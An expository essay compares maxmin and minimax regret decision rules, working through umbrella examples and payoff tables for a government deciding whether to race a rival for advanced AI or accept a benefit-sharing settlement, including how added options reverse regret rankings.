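# Minimax Regret and Maxmin in Decisions About Racing for Advanced AI

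## Two rules for choosing without probabilities

Maxmin and minimax regret are two rules for choosing without probabilities. Maxmin picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Given the same table of outcomes for advanced AI, a government that follows maxmin may settle with its rival, while one that follows minimax regret may race.

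The textbook advice for an uncertain choice is to assign each possibility a probability, use those probabilities to average the value of each option, and choose the option with the highest average. This doesn't work under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Minimax regret and maxmin are attempts to guide the choice without probabilities.

### Options, states and utilities

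In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), the economists Dominitz and Manski set out the common framework concisely. A decision maker faces a menu, the full set of options to compare. The decision maker can list the possible states of the world but does not know which is the true one. Each pairing of an option with a state has a utility, a number for how much the decision maker values the outcome.

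The first step is to discard weakly dominated options. An option is weakly dominated if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski find near consensus among researchers on this step, provided that identifying dominated options takes no effort. Researchers disagree about how to choose among the remaining options, because each is usually best in some state and beaten in another.

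Suppose a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Without one, a dry walk is worth 10 and a wet walk 3, since this walker doesn't much mind getting soaked. With one, a dry walk is worth 6 and a wet walk 4. The walker also owns a broken umbrella, worth 6 on a dry day and 2 on a wet one. The sound umbrella dominates the broken one because it is just as good on a dry day and better on a wet one. That leaves taking the sound umbrella or going without, and neither option dominates the other.

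| Option | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Worst utility | Regret if dry | Regret if wet | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Write u(c, s) for the utility of option c in state s. Maxmin (many authors spell it maximin) solves

max over c of [ min over s of u(c, s) ].

The worst utility is 4 with the umbrella and 3 without it, so the walker carries it. In a table of costs, where lower numbers are better, the same rule is called minimax cost.

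Minimax regret takes one more step. The regret of option c in state s is the utility of the best option on the menu in that state, minus the utility of c:

r(c, s) = [ max over d of u(d, s) ] − u(c, s).

The rule then solves

min over c of [ max over s of r(c, s) ].

The best outcome on a dry day is worth 10, so carrying the umbrella has a regret of 4. The best outcome on a wet day is worth 4, so leaving the umbrella at home has a regret of 1. These are the largest regrets for each choice, so under minimax regret the walker leaves the umbrella at home.

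Let x be the utility of getting soaked. Maxmin favors the umbrella whenever x is below 4, however slightly. Minimax regret favors it only when x is below 0, because only then does the regret of getting soaked, 4 − x, exceed the regret of carrying the umbrella on a dry day, which is 4. A bad enough soaking therefore decides the choice under either rule. With only two options and two states, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating rain and shine as equally likely and averaging the utilities, but this equivalence fails in larger tables.

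A less obvious difference is that things the choice cannot affect can change the decision under maxmin but not under minimax regret. Suppose the walker has a parched garden, so rain is worth an extra 10 with or without the umbrella. The payoffs in rain are now 14 with the umbrella and 13 without it. The worst outcome is 6 with the umbrella and 10 without it, so maxmin switches to leaving the umbrella, even though that does nothing for the garden. The regrets stay the same because the extra 10 cancels in the subtraction. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) raises the same problem for energy planners: the cost of building hydrogen infrastructure could change a minimax cost plan for power stations, even though the two are unrelated. The paper also compares the rules on tables of six costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Minimax cost gives an average cost of 0.343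 and minimax regret gives 0.329. The gain is modest, and random tables are a poor model of any real decision.

The two rules can rank the same options in nearly opposite orders. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) gives an example with four options in which the option that ranks first under maxmin ranks last under minimax regret.

### Wald's rule and Savage's complaint

Maxmin for decisions of this kind goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) builds the theory on results about two-person zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. The statistician is one player and nature is the other. To Wald, guarding against the worst seemed reasonable when probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them, though he did not assume that nature is actually hostile.

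The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in a 1951 review of Wald's 1950 book. Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Savage called Wald's criterion "ultrapessimistic" and objected that it could make evidence worthless. Savage illustrates the point in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first edition 1954) with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder means a loss of 1 unit of utility whether or not it is defective. Using it means a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it is not.

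Without further information, the owner discards the ladder under both rules. Replacing it guarantees −1, while using it could yield −10, and the largest regret is 2 for discarding and 9 for using. Suppose the owner can run a free test that is right 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, acting on the test has an expected payoff of −1.45, because the test passes a defective ladder one time in 20. That is worse than −1, so under maxmin the owner still discards the ladder whatever the test shows, and would do the same with any imperfect test. Under minimax regret the owner acts on the test, because the largest expected regret from doing so is only 0.45, compared with 2 for discarding.

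This is a good argument against maxmin, but Savage's own rule, minimax regret, may share the flaw. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes that Giovanni Parmigiani suggested this in 1992. Manski likewise cites a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye in which minimax regret disregards the data from a medical trial entirely. This happens in a special case where patients differ along a continuous scale and nothing is known about how their response to treatment varies along it. In ordinary trials with balanced groups, the rule comes close to choosing whichever treatment had the better average result.

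Savage claimed little originality for minimax regret. In the problems Wald had treated as typical, the best achievable result is zero in every state, so minimax regret and maxmin lead to the same choice. The two rules agree whenever the best achievable utility is the same in every state, because regret is then a fixed number minus utility.

Nor was Savage ever wholly convinced. The 1954 text considers an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it each carry a possible regret of one stake. Savage's version of the rule allows the chooser to randomize, and a coin toss halves the largest expected regret, so the rule has the person toss a coin. Yet almost anyone in 1954 would have thought a bet against obsolescence a sound investment. The example shows what it costs to throw away probabilities that one really has.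 (The walker could randomize too: leaving the umbrella four times in five cuts the largest expected regret from 1 to 0.8. Whether a coin toss belongs on the menu depends on who is choosing. A cabinet that settled a grave matter by lot would have some explaining to do.)

In the 1950s, Savage thought minimax regret was at best a rule of thumb, most persuasive when the largest regret of the option it picks is small compared with what the alternatives risk. Someone who chooses such an option can answer any critic by pointing out how little there is to lose. In the preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. By then he based the whole subject on personal probabilities.

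Manski has continued to defend minimax regret. An option's largest regret measures how far it can fall short of the best option because the decision maker doesn't know the true state, so an option with a small largest regret is close to the best in every state. Dominitz and Manski don't claim that following one criterion is more intelligent than following another. They leave the choice of criterion to the decision maker, as with the choice of utilities.

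### Regret as a number and regret as a feeling

Savage preferred "loss" to "regret", which seemed to him "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that the chooser must eventually find out what the better choice would have been. The name "regret" stuck, and the rule can be confused with theories of how people choose when they expect to feel regret. David Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, published such theories in 1982. Their theories describe behavior, use probabilities, and add to each outcome a term for the pain of comparing it with what might have been.

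A choice between $40 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing shows the difference between felt regret and Savage's calculated regret. Someone who takes the $40 will usually never learn how the coin would have landed, and so avoids a painful comparison. If the organizers toss the coin regardless, the person will learn the result, and experiments find that changes of this kind can alter what people choose. Savage's calculation is the same in both versions. If dollars stand in for utility, the sure payment has a regret of 60 if the toss would have won, and the toss has a regret of 40 if it loses, so the toss minimizes the maximum regret. A person could follow minimax regret without feeling any regret, or could follow it and bitterly regret the choice.

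### When some probabilities are available

Often the decision maker knows something about the probabilities, but not enough to settle on a single figure. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known treatment of this case in 1989. In their rule, the decision maker holds a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

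Suppose the walker's forecasters put the chance of rain between 30 and 60 percent. In the original table, without the garden, the lowest expected utility over that range is 4.8 for carrying the umbrella and 5.8 for leaving it. Under this form of maxmin, the walker therefore leaves the umbrella at home, whereas under plain maxmin the walker took it. This form is equivalent to plain maxmin if the set contains every possible probability, and to ordinary averaging if it contains only one.

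Regret can also be defined over a set of distributions. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) defines the regret of keeping one option rather than another as the largest expected gain from swapping, over all the distributions in the set. For the walker, swapping the umbrella for free hands could gain as much as 2.5 on average, and the reverse swap gains nothing anywhere in the range, so the two rules agree here. Manski describes a closely related rule, in which the decision maker averages the regrets and minimizes the largest average. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) traces the general idea of mixing averages with worst cases to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, which makes it as old as minimax regret.

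### What each rule needs to know

On a table of sure outcomes, maxmin needs only a ranking. The walker must know which of the four outcomes is worst, next worst and so on, and any numbers in that order will do. Regret needs more, because it subtracts. Lower the utility of a dry walk with free hands from 10 to 6.5 and the order of the outcomes is unchanged, but the regret of carrying the umbrella falls from 4 to 0.5, and minimax regret now takes the umbrella. Anyone who uses the rule has to be able to defend the sizes of the gaps between outcomes. (The version of maxmin with a set of distributions needs them as well, since it takes averages.)

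Savage admitted that people can seldom write down their utilities very accurately, but he saw a few ways around this. Sometimes a simple quantity, such as money, lives, hospital bed days or submarines sighted, tracks utility closely enough to replace it. Sometimes only success and failure matter, so utility can be 1 for success and 0 for failure. In that case, if at least one option succeeds in each state, the best achievable utility is always 1 and the two rules agree.

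Calculating regret also requires knowing the best achievable result in each state, and therefore the full menu of options. Even an option that nobody chooses can be the benchmark for the others, so adding or removing it can change how they rank, a problem called menu dependence.

Both rules need a list of states, and because they use no probabilities, a far-fetched state counts as much as a likely one. Dominitz and Manski stress that the chosen option can change markedly with the list. A list that is too short makes some options look dominated when they are not, and one that is too long leaves in options that credible information would have ruled out.

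### The terms of the AI decision

In the simplest case, the menu of options for advanced AI consists of racing and a settlement. Racing means speeding up AI development mainly to reach advanced AI before a rival does. A company that speeds up to meet customer demand is not racing in this sense. A settlement is an agreement under which rivals restrain development, share the benefits, or both.

The guaranteed share is the part of AI's benefits that an actor receives in every state if a settlement is kept, including states in which it would have won or lost a race. The share is not guaranteed if the rival can break the settlement without consequence. A decisive lead is an advantage in AI large enough to let its holder dominate its rivals. A government or company weighing the choice does not know whether being first by a few months would give it a decisive lead.

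## A guaranteed share against a gamble on winning: a worked table

Suppose a government can race a rival for advanced AI or accept a settlement that guarantees it a share of the benefits. It doesn't know whether the race is winnable, meaning that an all-out effort would give it a decisive lead. Racing is worth 100 if the race is winnable and 0 if it isn't. Settling is worth 40 either way, as long as the rival keeps the agreement. The numbers are illustrative, and each added unit of benefit is assumed to be worth as much as the last.

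| Option | Race winnable | Race unwinnable | Worst utility | Regret if winnable | Regret if unwinnable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Under maxmin, the government settles, because its worst utility is 40 if it settles and 0 if it races. Under minimax regret, it races, because settling when the race was winnable forgoes 60, while racing when it was unwinnable forgoes only the 40 it could have had by settling.

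### The midpoint condition

Write w for the utility of winning, s for the guaranteed share and l for losing, with w above s and s above l. The largest regret is w − s for settling and s − l for racing. Minimax regret therefore favors racing exactly when

s − l < w − s, or equivalently s < (w + l) / 2.

Under minimax regret, settling is the better choice only if the guaranteed share s is greater than the midpoint between the payoffs from winning and losing, which is 50 in the table. Under maxmin, s only has to be greater than the payoff from losing, l, which is 0 in the table, so a share of 1 would be enough. The two rules give different answers for every share between 0 and 50.

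This makes a settlement harder to negotiate. If both rivals face this table and the settlement divides 100 units between them, they can't both get more than 50, and unless the split is exactly even, minimax regret favors racing for the one who gets less. Under maxmin, both accept any split that gives each of them something. A settlement that enlarges the total, perhaps by avoiding duplicated spending, eases the problem. With 120 units to divide, each could get 60.

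In practice the value of the share would be uncertain too. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the conditions for choosing between two options whose values each lie in a range, when any value in one range can occur alongside any value in the other. Maxmin picks the option with the higher lower bound. Minimax regret picks the option whose lower bound falls less far short of the other's upper bound, which is the one with the higher midpoint. If the settlement could be worth from 20 to 70, its midpoint is 45, below the 50 for racing, so minimax regret still favors racing. If the range is 20 to 90, the midpoint is 55 and minimax regret favors settling, although the worst case is still 20. Negotiators can therefore make a settlement more attractive under minimax regret by raising its upper bound, whereas maxmin considers only the lower bound.

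### Even odds by the back door

The midpoint, (w + l)/2, is also the expected utility of racing at even odds, so minimax regret recommends the same choice here as weighting the outcomes equally, just as it did in the umbrella example. In a table this small, someone who adopts minimax regret to avoid naming a probability still acts as if the probability of winning were one half.

That can be a poor guess. If p is the probability of winning, racing has the higher expected utility when

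p > (s − l) / (w − l),

which is 0.4 in the table. A government that is well behind, and privately puts its chances at 10 percent, ought to settle if it trusts that estimate. Minimax regret favors racing for it all the same, just as it does for a front-runner with the same payoffs. Savage's 1954 bet on the internal combustion engine raised the same worry about throwing away what one knows.

The match with even odds also depends on how the states are divided. "Race unwinnable" covers at least two situations, one where the rival is too far ahead and one where advanced AI doesn't give anyone a decisive lead. If the table lists them as separate states with the same payoffs, equal weights on all three states bring the average for racing down to 33, below the 40 for settling. The largest regrets are still 60 for settling and 40 for racing, so minimax regret still favors racing. Puppe and Schlag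 (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, include such indifference to duplicated states among the axioms from which they derive both minimax regret and maxmin. This indifference is an advantage over equal weights, because how finely to divide the states is often arbitrary.

In larger tables there may be no probabilities that reproduce the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives an example with three options and three states. The first option costs 4, 3 and 3, the second costs 0, 5 and 2, and the third costs 5, 0 and 0. In each state at least one option costs nothing, so the costs are also the regrets, and minimax regret picks the first option because its largest regret is 4 rather than 5. Yet no set of probabilities gives that option the lowest average cost, because a coin toss between the other two has average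 costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than the first option's costs in every state.

### What tips the choice back to settling

Counting each unit of benefit equally is a strong assumption. A country would presumably spend the first gains from advanced AI on its most pressing needs and later gains on less pressing ones. Suppose utility is the square root of the benefit. Winning is then worth 10, a share of 40 is worth about 6.3, and losing is worth 0. The largest regret is about 3.7 for settling and 6.3 for racing, so minimax regret now favors settling. The break-even share is 25, which has a utility of 5.

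The value of losing matters just as much. If units are once again counted equally but losing the race is worth −50 to the government, the largest regret of racing rises to 90, compared with 60 for settling, so minimax regret again favors settling.

| Utility of benefits | Utility of losing | Share above which minimax regret favors settling |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | 60 |
| Proportional | 0 | 50 |
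| Square root | 0 | 25 |
| Cube root | 0 | 12.5 |
| Proportional | −50 | 25 |
| Proportional | −100 | 0 |

With a share of 40 and utility proportional to benefits, the tipping point is a loss of 20, only a fifth as bad as winning is good. Losing could be much worse than that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of two states competing to build superintelligence, includes a "winner's advantage" to represent an adversarial race whose loser faces geopolitical subordination. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, goes further in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, arguing that a state that believes it is losing may see an existential threat and resort to extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones.

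In this table, the horror of losing is a reason to settle, because only a government that races can lose. People often cite it as a reason to race, and it becomes one if settling leaves the government exposed to the same defeat, as it might when a rival can cheat.

Diminishing returns don't change the maxmin choice, because taking a square root changes the gaps between outcomes but not their order. Minimax regret depends on those gaps, so applying it requires measuring them. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) follows the standard approach of assuming a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, a scale that reflects how a person chooses between lotteries with known odds. To place the share on this scale, an analyst can ask the government what chance of winning everything, with nothing otherwise, would be just as good as a sure 40. If it answers 63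 percent, as a government with square-root utility would, the share is worth 0.63 on a scale where losing is 0 and winning is 1. Under minimax regret, the government should settle if it prefers its guaranteed share to a fair coin toss between everything and nothing, and race if it prefers the coin toss. It can make this comparison without knowing its odds in the actual race.

Bonanno also proposes a version of minimax regret that counts regret only if the decision maker will learn that another option would have been better. This reverses the choice in the original table. A government that settles receives 40 in either state, so it can't tell from the payoff whether it would have won. If it learns nothing else, its regret from settling is zero. A government that races and loses learns that settling would have been better, and its regret is 40. The modified rule therefore favors settling for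 any share better than losing, just as maxmin does. This makes sense for someone who wants to avoid a painful feeling, but it is less convincing as advice to a state, because its citizens lose as much from a forgone victory whether or not anyone discovers it.

### Drexler's Paretotopia

Drexler's main argument for settling is that the difference between winning and a decent share, w − s, hardly matters when the gains are large enough. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) imagines two parties dividing a unit of resources. Utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of a party's resources adds the same amount. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent, the other falls from 0.5 units to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90 percent, the other still ends up with 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Drexler calls the region of outcomes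 in which all parties gain enormously "Paretotopia".

Suppose the winner of a race takes all the growth and the loser keeps its original half unit. With logarithmic utility, the midpoint condition makes the break-even share the geometric mean of the winner's and loser's holdings (the square root of their product). After 50 percent growth, the winner has 1 unit and the loser 0.5, so the break-even share is 0.71 units, or 47 percent of the total. After thousandfold growth, the winner has 999.5 units and the loser still has 0.5, so the break-even share is about 22 units, or 2.2 percent of the total. In that case, a government with logarithmic utility that followed minimax regret would settle for almost any share its rival was likely to offer.

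The slogan's reason isn't quite right, though, because under logarithmic utility the gap between half the total and all of it, w − s, is one doubling however large the total is. The gap between sharing and being left behind, s − l, does grow. For a half share, it goes from 0.6 doublings after 50 percent growth to ten doublings after thousandfold growth. So w − s becomes small only relative to s − l. It shrinks in absolute terms only if utility flattens faster than a logarithm. A later essay with the same title as the talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, suggests that utility does. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care a lot about getting $200,000 instead, and much less about getting $200 million rather than $100 million, even though both are doublings.

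This is plausible for household consumption, but governments also want status and security, which depend on what their rivals have. Suppose a government cares only about the ratio of its own resources to its rival's. A thousandfold increase on both sides leaves that ratio unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, equality is halfway between winning and losing, so minimax regret favors settling only for a share above half. As with proportional utility, an uneven split therefore leaves the side with the smaller share better off racing under minimax regret.

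Drexler has anticipated the objection. On status, he replies in the essay that large differences in wealth can persist while everyone lives very well. (In the talk, his example is a world where billionaires build starships and the global poor have orbital spacecraft.) In the essay, he also concedes that the value some people place on power over others is still a problem. On security, he argues that strong enough defenses would let one side hold far more resources without threatening the other.

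The security reply matters more here, but its timing is a problem. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* lists, in order, the capabilities Drexler expects advanced AI to bring, and the mass deployment of verifiably defensive systems comes last. Governments would have to choose whether to race or settle long before then, while a rival's lead was still dangerous. The prospect of abundance makes a modest share look much better than it would in an ordinary economic contest, but it doesn't yet resolve a defense ministry's worries about relative power.

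The talk also argues that trying to grab everything provokes conflict, and that this risk makes the gain from greed negative. Maxmin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, so they can account for the conflict only by adding a state in which racing leads to war and does far worse than settling. This raises the largest regret of racing, just as a more painful defeat would.

### A catastrophe that no choice prevents

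Some disasters might happen whatever the government does, for instance because a third country builds an AI system that it can't control. We can add a state of the world in which this happens, where the government gets −1,000 if it has settled and −999 if it has raced, perhaps because the race funded slightly better shelters.

| Option | Race winnable | Race unwinnable | Catastrophe regardless | Worst utility | Largest regret |
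|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 40 | 40 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 60 |
| Race | 100 | 0 | −999 | −999 | 40 |

Maxmin now favors racing because racing does one unit better than settling in the new state, where both do badly. If the shelters had come with the settlement instead, maxmin would favor settling. The minimax regret choice doesn't change, because the regrets in the new state are only 1 for settling and 0 for racing. The disaster lowers both payoffs, so its size cancels out in the subtraction. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Edward Anderson and Stan Zachary count this among the main attractions of regret for planners. They argue that it makes little sense to give up large improvements in most states for a tiny one in a state where every option does badly.

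If the catastrophe is exactly as bad under both options, maxmin produces a tie. A natural repair is to ignore the tied outcomes and compare the next worst, which are 40 for settling and 0 for racing, so settling wins again. Maskin studies this "lexicographic" form of maxmin in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* and also introduces independence of non-discriminating states, the property that a state in which every option does equally well should not affect the choice. Minimax regret has this property, unlike plain maxmin. The repair works only for exact ties, so the one-unit difference in the table would still decide the choice.

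Defenders of maxmin could also restore the choice to settle by ignoring the bad states and applying the rule only to the good ones. Puppe and Schlag show that the usual axioms for maxmin allow this when every possible payoff in the bad states is lower than every possible payoff in the good ones, as it is here. But the same axioms also allow looking only at the bad states, so they don't determine which states the government should consider.

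All this assumes that the choice has almost no effect on whether catastrophe occurs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the opposite case. Two firms develop a technology while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which never falls and usually rises as the firm gets further ahead of it. Racing therefore makes disaster more likely, so the loss from disaster can't cancel out when regrets are calculated. In the government's table, a state where racing brings catastrophe (−1,000) and settling avoids it (40) gives racing a regret of 1,040, and both rules then favor settling.

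In intermediate cases, catastrophe happens either way but racing makes it worse. Minimax regret favors settling if racing worsens the outcome by more than 60, the most that settling could forgo in the other cases. When the stakes are in the thousands, even a small effect on the catastrophe is enough to exceed 60. Anyone who argues for racing on the grounds that catastrophe is unavoidable therefore has to show that racing has very little effect on how bad it is.

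### Tossing a coin, racing partway and hedging

So far the government has had to choose one option outright. If it can randomize, minimax regret recommends a lottery, as it did for the walker. Let q be the probability of racing. The expected regret is 60(1 − q) if the race is winnable and 40q if it isn't. Raising q reduces one and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

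60(1 − q) = 40q, which gives q = 0.6.

The largest expected regret is then 24, compared with 40 for racing outright. Manski proved the general result in 2007, and *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) sets it out. When neither of two options dominates the other, minimax regret always calls for a lottery between them if lotteries are allowed. Each option's probability is its largest possible gain over the other, divided by the sum of the two largest gains. Maximizing expected utility never requires a lottery. Maxmin requires one in some tables but not here, because any chance of racing lowers the average payoff in the unwinnable state below 40.

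With the lottery, minimax regret also no longer matches expected utility at even odds. At those odds, expected utility favors racing for certain, whereas minimax regret with randomizing gives racing a probability of only 0.6. The lottery is consistent with expected utility if the chance of winning is 40 percent, because racing, settling and any mixture of the two then have the same expected utility. Whether minimax regret corresponds to a 50 percent or a 40 percent chance of winning therefore depends on whether the government is willing to randomize, which has nothing to do with its actual chances.

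*Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that planners often can't split or randomize, for instance because the law requires them to treat equals equally. Then the minimax-regret choice is the option whose share in the ideal mixture is at least half. Here that is racing, and having to choose outright raises the largest regret by 16 units.

The lottery loses its advantage once the coin lands, because the government is then either racing or settling and again risks a regret of 40 or 60. The figure of 24 is only an average over possible tosses. A real split between the two options could keep the regret at 24 in every case. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) draws this distinction for medical treatments. When the data give no information about which treatment is better, many rules tie on average regret, including some that in effect let noise in the data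 determine everyone's treatment. Average *squared* regret penalizes large errors more heavily. In the problem the paper analyzes, the best rule for minimizing it is to ignore the data and give each treatment to half the patients. In the race table, the average squared regret in the winnable state is 1,440 for the lottery and 576 for a true split.

A government may not be able to split its choice this way. Treating 60 percent of patients with one drug gives 60 percent of the benefit of treating them all, because each patient's recovery is separate, but effort in a race for a decisive lead may not bring proportional returns. Suppose the government puts in 60 percent of the effort and keeps 40 percent of the settlement. If returns are proportional, it gets 76 when the race is winnable and 16 when it isn't, so its regret is 24 in both states. If 60 percent of the effort loses a winnable race,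 the government gets 16 in both states. Its largest regret is then 84, worse than for either racing or settling outright, and settling dominates this kind of partial race. The rival may also refuse to honor a partial agreement.

Racing at partial speed makes more sense when there is no finish line, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to an all-out race and change it at any time. Two equally capable firms can advance exactly in step with the safety threshold and run no risk of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* restricts each state to a complete pause or a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, on the grounds that governments actually decide this way. That restriction suits a contest for a decisive lead better than a contest for market share.

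A government might hedge by signing a settlement and keeping its laboratories, chips and staff ready in case the agreement fails or the race turns out to be winnable. This is different from going at 60 percent speed. Suppose staying ready lowers the government's payoff by 10 units, to 30, if the race is unwinnable, and gives it 70 if the race is winnable. The largest regret is then 30, lower than for racing or settling outright. Any hedge beats outright racing under minimax regret if it yields more than 60 when the race is winnable and more than 0 when it isn't. Under maxmin, the plain settlement is still better because its worst payoff is 10 units higher.

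Drexler's proposals are somewhat like this. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* recommends that rivals begin with joint work on verification and safety standards, which need not require either side to give up its position. They could still turn to cooperation after a period of arms racing, in what Drexler calls a "late pivot". The figure of 70 is hard to justify, though. If a few months' delay is enough to lose a decisive lead, a government that starts late recovers little, and the hedge is worth no more than the settlement it began with.

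## How a third option can reverse the regret ranking

Adding a hedge can change the government's choice because the hedge may be the best option available. Under minimax regret, a new option can change the choice even if the government rejects it. If the new option is the best one in some state, it raises the regret of every other option in that state. The option that previously ranked first may then have a higher maximum regret than another existing option. A new option can't reverse the maxmin ranking of existing options, because an option's worst utility doesn't depend on which others are available.

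### Two reversals

The government in the earlier example can settle for 40 in both states, or race and get 100 if the race is winnable and 0 if it isn't. Under minimax regret, it races. An official then proposes a slow, heavily safeguarded national program. If the race is winnable, going slowly loses it, so the program is worth only 20. If the race is unwinnable, perhaps because speed gives nobody a decisive lead, the program produces systems that hospitals and banks trust, and is worth 90.

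| Option | Race winnable | Race unwinnable | Worst utility | Regret if winnable | Regret if unwinnable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Safeguarded program | 20 | 90 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Adding the new program makes the government switch from racing to settling, even though it doesn't choose the program and the payoffs from settling and racing haven't changed. The largest regret of racing rises from 40 to 90. The largest regret of settling stays at 60, because it comes from the winnable state, where the program does badly.

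The reversal can also go the other way. Suppose the guaranteed share is worth 60. The largest regret is then 40 for settling and 60 for racing, so the government settles. Now suppose it has a third option, an all-out program that includes attacks on the rival's laboratories, an idea that comes up in the American debate over China. The program is worth 170 if the race is winnable and −60 if it isn't.

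| Option | Race winnable | Race unwinnable | Worst utility | Regret if winnable | Regret if unwinnable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 60 | 60 | 60 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Race and attack | 170 | −60 | −60 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The government rejects the attacks but now races. Under maxmin it settles in both examples, with or without the extra option.

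The reversals don't depend on these exact numbers. In the first example, any program worth between 60 and 100 in the unwinnable state and less than 40 in the winnable one has the same effect. In the second, the attacks must be worth more than 120 if the race is winnable and fail badly enough if it isn't that the government rejects them. Savage examined two-state tables in general and found that reversals typically occur over ranges of payoffs.

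In both examples, the winner under minimax regret is a strange compromise between two more extreme options. In the first table, settling loses to both racing and the safeguarded program when the government compares the options two at a time, yet it wins when all three are present. The same is true of racing in the second table. No estimate of the odds would give either winner the highest expected utility, because a lottery between the other two options does better in both states. In the first table, a coin toss between racing and the safeguarded program has an expected utility of 60 if the race is winnable and 45 if it isn't, compared with 40 from settling in either case. In the second, a lottery with a 40 percent chance of the attacks and a 60 percent chance of settling has expected utilities of 104 and 12, compared with 100 and 0 for racing.

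A government that can randomize avoids that problem. In the first table, minimax regret then assigns a probability of about 47 percent to racing, 53 percent to the safeguarded program, and zero to settling. Menu dependence remains, however. If the program were worth −50 rather than 20 in the winnable state, the best lottery would leave it out, but adding it to the menu would still cut the probability of racing from 60 percent to 10 percent.

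*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park 2026) describes the mechanism as a game against nature. When that game has an equilibrium, someone following a minimax rule chooses as if maximizing expected utility under a "least favorable" set of probabilities, which depends on the available options. With lotteries allowed, the implied chance that the race is winnable is 40 percent when the only options are settling and racing. Adding the program worth 20 and 90 raises it to 53 percent, even though a proposal for a domestic program is no evidence about whether the race is winnable.

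### Going round in a circle

With three states, minimax regret can fail to rank options consistently even two at a time.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Between A and B, the rule picks B, because A can fall 6 short of B (in state 2), while B can fall at most 3 short of A. Between B and C it picks C, because B can fall 6 short in state 3. Between C and A it picks A, because C can fall 6 short in state 1. These choices form a cycle. On the full menu, all three options tie with a largest regret of 6. Under maxmin they tie in every comparison, since each has a worst utility of 0.

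A committee that compared these options in pairs and carried the winner forward would always end up with the last one it considered, so whoever set the order could choose the outcome. For example, if the committee compared A with B first, B would win and then lose to C. A person who held A and would pay a small fee for each apparent improvement could pay to trade A for B, B for C, and C for A, ending up with the original option and less money.

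Cycles in pairwise comparisons need at least three states. With only two, comparing two options by minimax regret gives the same result as comparing their average payoffs at even odds, and a ranking by averages can't form a cycle. The two reversals above therefore occur even though the government's pairwise comparisons are consistent, because those comparisons don't predict what it chooses from three options.

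### The objection and what followed

The classic objection to minimax regret comes from the statistician Herman Chernoff. Manski recounts in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* that Chernoff argued in 1954 that the rule sometimes violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option can't change the choice among the old ones unless the new option itself wins. The idea was circulating by 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) notes that Leonid Hurwicz's work that year took its axioms from an unpublished discussion paper by Chernoff. The mathematician John Milnor also compared rules by their axioms in a RAND memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), which appeared in print in 1954.

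Chernoff listed the properties that a scientist should require of any decision rule. With a finite number of states, no rule had them all. After Chernoff dropped one requirement, the only rule that met the rest was to treat every state as equally likely. That rule depends on how finely one divides the states, a fault already seen in the race table.

Savage replied to Chernoff in 1954 with a joke about a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, a duck will do instead of a chicken or a ham. Savage agreed that it would be absurd to call what such a rule picks the best available choice, but said that nobody did. People used minimax regret as a rule of thumb where "best" had no workable meaning, either because they didn't believe in personal probabilities or because theirs were too vague.

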